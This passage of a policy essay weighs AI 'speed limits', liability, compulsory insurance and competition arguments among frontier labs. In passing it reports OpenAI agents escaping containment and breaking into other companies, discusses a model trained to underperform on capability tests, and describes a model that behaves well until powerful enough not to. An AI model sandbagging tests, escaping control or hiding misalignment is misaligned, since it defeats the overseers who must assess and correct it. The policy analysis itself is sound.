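Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days, during which it may use a new model for safety work but not for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior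 capability researchers, to safety and security. That move may slow its research more than the 14-day wait does.

Anthropic has suggested a limit based on time, while OpenAI has proposed one based on ability. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the labs to agree on how smart AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman has described to his employees three proposals that the industry has discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that he will have trouble getting every lab to agree on how to slow down.

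### What a limit could fix

A speed limit has to apply to something inspectors can measure. There are at least five candidates, and each leaves labs some way to comply and still race.

| What the law limits | What inspectors measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Operations used in each training run | Blocks large safe models along with dangerous ones |
| Share of computing power for capability research | How each lab divides its chips | Holds back useful research as much as risky research |
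| Size of a capability jump | Test scores, or how well a model predicts text | Delays a much better model even if it is safe |
| Interval between models | Dates when training starts or a model goes on sale | Delays safer replacements too |
| Use of AI in AI research | Which models researchers use, and for what | Leaves researchers with older tools |

Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but a fixed cap would loosen as training methods improved, just as the fixed thresholds in state laws do. If better methods doubled what a lab could get from each operation every year, then after three years a lab under a fixed cap could train a model that would require eight times the cap today. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks such gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity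 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). If so, a cap on computing power would fail to limit much of the progress that people want to slow.

Another approach is to limit the share of its computing power that a lab spends on making models more capable. Under one proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a lab would use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent to build better models. A lab with a million chips could use 50,000 of them for that purpose, or 100,000 if it bought another million, so the rule still rewards the company that buys the most chips.

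A lab could also have a friendly customer use its models to generate training data, and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data. It would also make labs publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions. A lab that disguised capability research as safety research would then give that work away to its rivals. But a lab that has to publish its safety research may keep its best methods out of the experiments, which would then reveal less about its real models.

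A limit on the size of a capability jump more directly targets what people fear. But if the law relied on test scores, a lab could train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out its hidden ability. A lab could also make small gains in quick succession. If the rule allowed a gain of 5 points per model, a lab that finished a model every month could gain 60 points a year.

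Pachocki proposes using perplexity to set a limit, rather than a list of tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts unseen text, one small piece (a token) at a time, and a lower number is better. He wants developers to promise not to go below an agreed value until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On OpenAI's own source code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki expects powerful new capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37 percent, and a model at 0.69 would give it about 50 percent.

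The labs would first have to measure perplexity the same way. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity look lower, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in four. One treats the word as a single token and scores 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of one in two, and scores 0.69, although it predicts the word no better. Measuring per character on a shared text would fix this. A harder problem is that Pachocki's measure describes a model after pretraining, so a lab could stop pretraining at the limit and put its effort into later stages of training.

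A minimum interval between models would prevent a rapid series of small steps. A six-month interval would have prevented Google DeepMind from releasing four models in seven weeks. But a lab allowed only two releases a year has a reason to make each leap as big as possible, and it could avoid the rule by continually updating one model without ever calling it new. The interval works better with a limit on the size of each jump, because together they cap the gain per year.

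The remaining candidate is to restrict the use of AI to build better AI, which Amodei's waiting period would do. With a two-month wait, Lab B in the earlier example could not have used its unreleased model to speed up its research during the review. The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter rule, under which labs could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. It notes that this rule has the largest effect if AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, so someone who doubts that this is happening should expect the rule to hold labs back very little.

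Labs could get around a waiting period too. Amodei's would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could build a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. A lab that did wait could have its new model write training data or research plans in the meantime and use them afterward. Inspectors would have to judge whether each use of a model counted as AI research, and an exception for safety work would make this harder.

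Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, the 14-day version would postpone this by only 84 days, or 14 days per generation. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by roughly 12 to 18 months. Both results assume that research stops during each wait, but it would continue with the previous model. Häggström thinks Anthropic should simply stop, whatever its competitors do.

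### Bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal speed limit. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would put government evaluators inside the labs and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, long after the period in which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet.

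Officials can act quickly when they want to. In the summer of 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and the administration made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). But restricting one company gives its rivals a reason to hurry, because they have a chance to overtake it.

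In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under a speed limit, the leading lab can still expect to reach superintelligence first. A ban would remove that incentive to race if labs believed it would last. They would still compete on the systems the ban allowed, though, and any lab that expected a later Congress to lift the ban would want to be as close as possible to building what it prohibited.

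Much also depends on which traits count as precursors. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would cover models people already use. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His position is closer to Casar's narrower idea, a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Casar called a priority for the next Congress. Amodei also thinks no company should let AI build its own successors without human involvement.

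### The leaders' advantage, unused chips and lost benefits

Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. Whether a limit would preserve such a lead depends on its form. Suppose Lab A's model scores 60 on some test and Lab B's scores 50. If the law lets each gain 10 points a year, Lab B could stay 10 points behind for as long as the law lasts. If the law instead forbids any model above 65, Lab B can catch up while Lab A is held at 65. A ceiling therefore helps smaller companies more, but it also leaves more labs level with each other just before the government raises it, when a close race may be most dangerous.

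Labs would also keep buying chips while a limit was in force. If a lab's supply doubled every year and the law held its training runs at today's size for two years, the lab would have four times as much computing power when the law expired, and could use it to speed up development suddenly. Making labs serve customers with the extra chips would not prevent this, since many of the same chips can be used for training. Government could raise the limit in small steps instead of ending it all at once. The AI Futures Project worries about this problem mainly for international agreements, because it expects a purely domestic limit to be short.

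Another objection is that officials would be setting limits on a technology they understand less well than the labs do. Pachocki himself says he does not know what capabilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. Its example is an average of about 1 percent per company per month. For three companies over a year and a half, this amounts to about a 40 percent chance of an AI takeover, compared with the 75 percent the group assumes at full speed.

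A risk limit would let a careful lab go faster, but nobody could check the risk estimates directly, and officials could use them to punish a company they disliked. A rule about computing shares is cruder, but it treats every lab alike and violations are easier to prove. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends starting with simple rules.

Any effective limit would delay some benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because labs could move staff and chips to spreading existing AI and building defenses against its dangers. This is a good answer for benefits that current models can provide, but not for a cure that only a better model could find.

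They would have government identify the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and set thresholds that trigger limits only if labs reach them. Someone who expects AI research to stay bottlenecked could agree to this, since the limits might never take effect. The evidence on acceleration is mixed. Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's independent capabilities benchmark showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. In November, however, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

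Competition from China limits how long a domestic rule could last. The AI Futures Project estimates that American labs lead by about four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if they stopped, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models. Amodei hopes to gain more time through a deal with China that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

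If the labs have only about a year to spare, it matters when they use it. The AI Futures Project would save most of it until AI can do all of a lab's software engineering, since models will then be more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Fixed shares of computing power would instead add most of the time earlier, while models are still relatively weak.

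## The case for liability and compulsory insurance

A liability rule makes each lab pay for the harm it causes but lets it set its own pace, whereas every speed limit requires officials to pick a number, such as a share of computing power or a waiting period in days. A lab that expects to pay will count more of the risk it imposes on others when it decides whether to spend another month on tests, and officials don't need to know how long the tests should take. If one lab's methods are safer, it can move faster than its rivals.

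Liability also covers conduct that narrower rules miss. A test required before release doesn't apply to a model that a lab uses only internally, but anyone injured by that model can still sue.

### What injured people have to prove

American law handles most accidents under negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects this to be very difficult to prove with AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he explains that the plaintiff must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that courts don't count declining to build the model as one. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, a lab can take every reasonable precaution and still release a dangerous one.

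Racing further weakens negligence law, because courts judge reasonable care partly by what other companies do. If every lab skips a test, skipping it starts to look normal. Customers also have trouble suing because software contracts usually disclaim all liability. Courts stopped accepting such disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still accept them for software, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. The disclaimers don't bind bystanders, who never signed the contract.

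Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The law already applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The examples in Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts could put the training of unpredictable AI systems in the same category, or legislatures could tell them to.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if their own insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth. This objection is serious for everyday accidents but weaker for catastrophes, because hardly anyone is insured against them now.

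### A trillion-dollar accident

Suppose a lab can gain $200 million by skipping a test, but skipping it adds a 0.1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. If the lab must pay for all the harm, skipping the test adds $1 billion to its expected damages. The lab would lose $800 million on average by skipping the test, so it runs it.

If the lab has only $100 billion, the accident would bankrupt it, so its expected damages are only $100 million. Skipping the test now earns it $100 million on average, while the victims bear an expected $900 million in losses that nobody will repay. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Testing would become the better choice only if the lab had more than $200 billion to lose. A lab that could pay the full trillion would also skip the test if it thought the harm was so hard to prove in court that the victims had only a one-in-ten chance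 of winning.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thought Google's parent company and Meta could easily absorb a $20 billion judgment, while OpenAI and Anthropic might survive one only if investors put in more money. Anthropic has since gone public, which probably makes raising money easier. But even the richest companies he examined had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a trillion-dollar judgment could ruin any of them.

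### Charging for disasters in advance

Weil wants courts to make AI companies pay for the risk of the largest disasters before they happen, using punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. His example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The same misalignment could have caused something far worse, so Weil would make the company pay for that risk as well as for the injuries.

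Each patient's punitive damages, S, would be:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or released the system. CP is this patient's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. EP measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by 10 percent. EA is the average of this figure across all the injuries.

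Weil supposes the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a jury valued 8 billion lives at $10 million each, N would be $80 billion. A patient who suffered $1 million of the $100 million in total injuries would get 1 percent of N, or $800 million, if the injury was of the average kind. A company that prevented half the injuries without making extinction less likely would still owe $80 billion, divided among fewer patients. It could reduce the bill only by reducing the risk of extinction or by preventing every injury.

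Awards this large would need a big change in the law. Courts now allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil says courts have never based them on harm that did not happen. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be 800 times. Weil thinks legislation is the likelier route, but a legislature cannot override a constitutional limit. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000, the bill would be $800 billion, which would bankrupt most labs, so the scheme can charge the full price only for very small risks.

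Juries would also have to estimate N, with help from experts and tests of the model. Weil replies in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that every program to reduce AI risk depends on estimating harm that has not happened. That is true, but a regulator can require better containment based on a rough estimate, while a jury has to name a sum. Two juries could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

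The scheme also depends on small accidents happening before a catastrophe. Weil concedes that it would work poorly if labs expected few such warnings, and that a lab might prevent the small accidents while doing little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Insurers as inspectors

Weil would also require labs to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A lab could not train or release such a model until an insurer agreed to cover it. The lab would pay for the danger through its premium before any harm occurred. The insurer could charge less for good security, inspect the lab, and refuse to cover a lab that skipped its tests. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that insurance probably won't work without liability, because an insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to check the lab.

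In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil presents insurers as an alternative to the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. A lab can shop for a lenient verifier, whereas an insurer that is too lenient loses money when an accident happens. He notes that fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company, in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electricity, then a new and dangerous technology.

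Weil would base premiums on a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the lab deploys it. A new frontier training run would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, which would give labs a reason to let inspectors in. He would also make insurers disclose their assessments, which could reduce mistrust among rival labs.

The main difficulty is that, by Trout's estimate, no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. Suppose the lab with $100 billion buys that much. A skipped test adds $20 million to the insurer's expected losses, so the insurer raises the premium by about that amount. The lab's total expected cost of skipping is then $120 million, still well below the $200 million it gains. The insurer could insist on the test, but it would make more money by charging an extra $30 million and letting the lab skip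 it.

Insurance works much better for smaller, more likely accidents. A 5 percent chance of a $20 billion accident also costs $1 billion on average, and an insurer could cover the full loss. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, but he argues that the same precautions often reduce both kinds of risk. Better containment, for example, might have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping in July, and would also help against a more dangerous model. Fewer precautions reduce both risks when the extreme risk comes from a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to.

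Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for its accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think AI insurers would struggle to counteract this, because cyber insurers struggled to. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data on losses. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, partly because customers who disliked intrusive inspections could switch to a competitor. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often didn't lower them. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

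Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage. Insurers can charge a lot when they are unsure of the risk, but a high premium makes a lab safer only if the lab can lower it by being careful. Cyber insurers mostly failed to offer their customers that option.

Trout proposes that one specialist insurer cover the few leading labs, for catastrophes only, so that no competitor can undercut it. Ideally the labs would own it jointly as a mutual, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favors a mutual. It suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their investment if a disaster happens, but notes that labs know far more about the risk than the buyers would.

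### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear plants already pool their liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. After a severe release of radiation, plant owners must give up most of their legal defenses, and in return the act limits what they pay. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

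| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Private insurance** | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| **Shared assessment** | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, equally | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| **Surcharge** | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, or about $0.75 billion |
| **Anything further** | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

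The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year toward the shared assessment, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount.

No American nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused the Japanese public more than $90 billion in damage. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion.

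Supporters of the cap say it guarantees victims money they might get more slowly, or not at all, through ordinary lawsuits. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute (2002), calls the cap a subsidy that weakens owners' reasons to prevent the worst accidents and leaves more of the prevention to regulators. He admits that nobody knows how large the subsidy is, and that an owner would still lose a great deal from the damage to its own plant. For the lab in the example, a legal cap of $100 billion would have the same effect as having only $100 billion, so skipping the test would be profitable.

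Equal sharing weakens incentives further, because the owner of the failed reactor pays the same assessment as everyone else. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) slightly overstates the problem in saying that this gives owners no reason to consider the cost of hazards peculiar to their own plants. In 1987, private insurers could cut a plant's premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent for its safety record, according to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987). But premiums are small, averaging about $1.5 million per site in 2025.

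Dubin and Rothwell modeled how soon an owner would install a new safety system. When all owners faced the same assessment of up to $65 million, the owner waited 3.58 years. When installing the system cut the owner's assessment by 30 percent, the wait fell to 1.65 years. These delays are calculated rather than observed, but they are a good reason for an AI pool to charge careless labs more.

In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed a similar pool for AI, called shared residual liability. If a lab could not pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier labs would pay the rest. With five labs worth $100 billion each, victims in the example could collect $500 billion. The careless lab would still lose only its own $100 billion, so it would still want to skip the test. The other four would face $400 million in expected losses and would want to stop it from skipping the test, much as nuclear companies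 inspect one another's plants. They would need a right to inspect the lab and some power to penalize it.

### What insurers cover now

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are now withdrawing this cover. In January 2026, the organization that drafts most standard American liability forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Lyons illustrates insurers' worry with the example of a faulty AI inspector on a production line, which could approve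 thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

Insurers have not settled on how to treat AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, cites a September report that found most insurers' policies still did not address it. Law360 reported that some British insurers are adding explicit cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for chatbot errors. Start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also want to sell or price AI cover. Harbor, which raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

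Insurers have not agreed on which AI safety practices to require. In the 2010s, their worries about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Such measures may not help much with AI, since *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92 percent of AI incidents. Hinton's interviewee, Erin Kenneally, runs a company that aims to give insurers better evidence, so she has an interest in saying they need it.

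Most AI insurance is for businesses that use AI, not for labs that might cause a catastrophe. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. If Congress required catastrophe cover and no insurer would sell it, the labs would have to stop. Weil thinks the system is working if a lab slows down because it cannot afford its premium. But insurers would then be limiting how fast labs develop AI, with less public debate than Congress would have had.

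### Proposals in legislatures

Some current proposals would increase labs' liability, while others would reduce it. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The FRONTIER Act does not require insurance, though Weil thinks a simple amendment could add it. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organization's standards. Connecticut has enacted a milder version, a pilot program in which certification helps a company in court but does not fully protect it. Virginia is studying the idea.

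A liability shield encourages labs to earn the certificate, but it also leaves them with no reason to reduce dangers the certificate doesn't cover. The shield would help reduce racing only if the standards were strict, and labs would have good reason to lobby for easy ones.

### Proof, delay and the prize

Even a lab with plenty of money may escape paying. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Schwarcz and Wolff also worry that liability encourages secrecy. After cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff later used the record. If AI labs did the same, they would have less to share with each other about their accidents. Compulsory incident reports would help labs learn from each other and give insurers some of the data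 they lack.

Lawsuits are also slow. The last litigation over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident, whereas leading labs are months apart. A lab might reasonably expect the race to be over before it paid anything. The best argument for adding insurance to liability is that premiums are due immediately, but they reflect only the harm that insurers expect to pay for.

Liability also doesn't reduce the reward for taking the lead, because no court will make a lab pay damages for customers it won by being first. Suppose that skipping the test in the trillion-dollar example also wins the lab the lead, which raises the value of skipping from $200 million to $2 billion. The lab would then skip the test even if it expected to pay for all the harm. Trout, who once thought that labs' inability to pay was the main problem, now considers the race for market share at least as important.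 He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents.

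## The case for leaving competition alone

The remedies described so far would all change the terms on which the labs compete, but some people would leave those terms as they are. They argue that competition already rewards careful companies, that a joint slowdown would protect the leading companies, or that restraint in the US would let China take the lead. Few critics hold all three views, and some who hold one of them still want government to act.

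### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei is the best-known defender of the idea that competition can make labs safer, though he also wants legislation. In his November essay, he describes several ways one careful company can influence the rest. It can publish safety methods for its rivals to copy, and detailed analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. It can also use a responsible practice to attract recruits, customers and good press until its rivals adopt the practice too.

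Amodei's main evidence is that rivals took more interest in Anthropic's responsible practices after hearing about them from recruits. He helped bring this about, since he asks candidates who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down.

Rewards of this kind could solve the problem in the two-lab example. Suppose customers and recruits worth 3 move from a lab that skips its tests to one that runs them. A lab that skips while its rival tests then gets 9 instead of 12, and the rival gets 7 instead of 4. Each lab now gains 1 by testing, whatever the other does, so both test without any law or agreement. This works only if the reward is large enough and customers and recruits can see which lab is testing.

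Some researchers do choose employers for their commitment to safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted other top engineers. OpenAI's board set up its safety committee the same month Leike resigned. The timing fits Amodei's account, although OpenAI was also facing public criticism. In September 2026, Anthropic offered to admit outside evaluators, and within hours Altman promised to match the offer. This is better evidence that labs copy each other, but he responded so quickly that recruiting had little to do with it.

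Money makes recruits' stated reasons harder to trust. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the founder of one coaching company said this made sense if it raised a salary by $200,000. Anthropic's interviews include one about its culture, so applicants have a good reason to learn to praise its safety practices. Amodei reportedly worries that some new employees come for the money more than the mission, according to Eastern Eye. Contracts can also delay researchers who want to leave. Google DeepMind has reportedly made some staff wait six to 12 months before joining a rival.

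Customers seem to reward capability more reliably than caution. The technology critic Cory Doctorow says that OpenAI's best customers switched to Claude almost overnight after a major update. He exaggerates, but switching between chatbots is easy. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promise in September to slow down unsettled some of their startup customers. Customers may well prefer a tested model to an untested one and still not want to wait longer for the next one. The race to the top is therefore more plausible as a way to stop companies from cutting corners on safety than as a way to slow them down.

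Amodei's strategy for influencing rival AI companies may make racing on speed worse. He admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A lab that follows his strategy has to stay close to the frontier, which gives its competitors a reason to hurry.

Similar behavior also doesn't prove that one lab persuaded the others. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could also explain why rival labs have similar safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House commitments before either published a framework.

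Amodei's view would have better support if rivals had adopted a burdensome practice, without legal pressure, after losing recruits or customers for lacking it. His essay does not name the practices, so outsiders cannot check whether any meet this standard. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is a possible test, because it slows the company and no law requires it. His case becomes much stronger if OpenAI and Google adopt a similar wait, and weaker if Anthropic drops its own when a rival pulls ahead, as it dropped its general pledge to pause.

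### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies turn rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

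He explained the charge on a podcast in March 2026, saying Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would have to ask Washington before releasing new models or selling AI chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that he thought Anthropic's motive might be ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. This strengthens his argument, because a licensing system could protect the leading companies even if they proposed it in good faith. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Most startups and open-source developers lack these resources.

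Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026). California's law partly supports him, because its revenue threshold exempts nearly every startup from the main duties. Sacks has a better argument against licensing, because a young company that reached the frontier would also need approval and might run out of money while waiting.

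*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks dared the labs to slow down in September, suggesting that they agree not to build superintelligence and ask for nothing in return. He opposed an antitrust waiver, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline the labs. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

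His advice has two problems. He recommends that the labs agree not to build something, but the plaintiffs in *Buist* are suing over just such an agreement, and he opposes the protection that would make it safe to sign. He also relies on product liability, which is weaker in America than he suggests because courts still accept disclaimers for software. The European Union's rules are closer to what he describes. From December 9, 2026, they treat software as a product under strict liability, so injured people won't have to prove that the developer was careless.

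The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz made a broader version of the argument in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), which calls bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. In a July 2026 interview, Horowitz applied this to open models, which anyone can download and run. He called them critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a few labs came to dominate AI (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, *Ben Horowitz*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued the same month that wide access to powerful AI would protect people from control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

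Both men have a financial interest in the argument, since Horowitz's firm invests in startups and Meta was trying to catch up with the leading labs. Joe Lonsdale's warning is more surprising because he has invested in Anthropic. He says the safety rules that Anthropic and OpenAI favor could create an oligopoly with too much influence over public policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He would profit from such an oligopoly as a shareholder, although he also invests in younger companies that it might hurt.

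### The case against letting the industry decide

Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, distrusts the leading labs for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks they are too weak to survive competition. Because customers can switch so easily, a lab that spends a fortune on a better model keeps its lead only until a rival releases the next one. He compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in place.

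He argues that the labs could escape competition through an agreement, but antitrust law forbids one and customers could turn to Chinese open models. A panic about superintelligence would solve both problems, he says, because the government might then permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models. He points out that large technology companies have made secret deals before, including promises not to hire one another's engineers.

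Doctorow's theory explains why labs might want a slowdown even if AI were harmless. It does not show that AI is harmless, and OpenAI's agents did break into other companies in July. An agreement can also be both profitable for its members and good for the public. The theory would gain support if the labs lobbied hard for an exemption and a ban on open models but resisted inspections and capability limits, and lose support if they accepted a ceiling that stopped the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. The record so far is mixed. Amodei's November principles include such a ceiling, but the draft bill Anthropic circulated a month earlier was weak.

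Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to his plan. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf thinks each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any that get in its way.

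Karpf's main example is the evaluators Amodei would place inside each lab. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk to end up applying for a job at the lab. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose accounts it approved before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

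Free-market and anti-monopoly critics can therefore unite against a slowdown run by the labs, but they favor different policies. Sacks and Horowitz see government as the main threat to competition, so they would keep it from licensing models and leave startups free to challenge the leaders. Doctorow and Karpf see the big companies as the main threat, and Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who says the commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. A law that set binding limits, with inspectors who answered to the government, would meet much of Karpf's objection but strengthen Sacks's.

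### China and the open-weight gap

Even a fair and well-enforced American limit would not bind Chinese labs. Axios reports that American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Supporters of deregulation often say it is needed to keep up with Chinese competitors (Fortune, 2026). *Ben Horowitz* (2026), an interview summary from his firm a16z, blames the Biden administration's preference for closed models for China's lead in open ones.

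The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. Open-weight models are the easiest to compare with closed American ones.

| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
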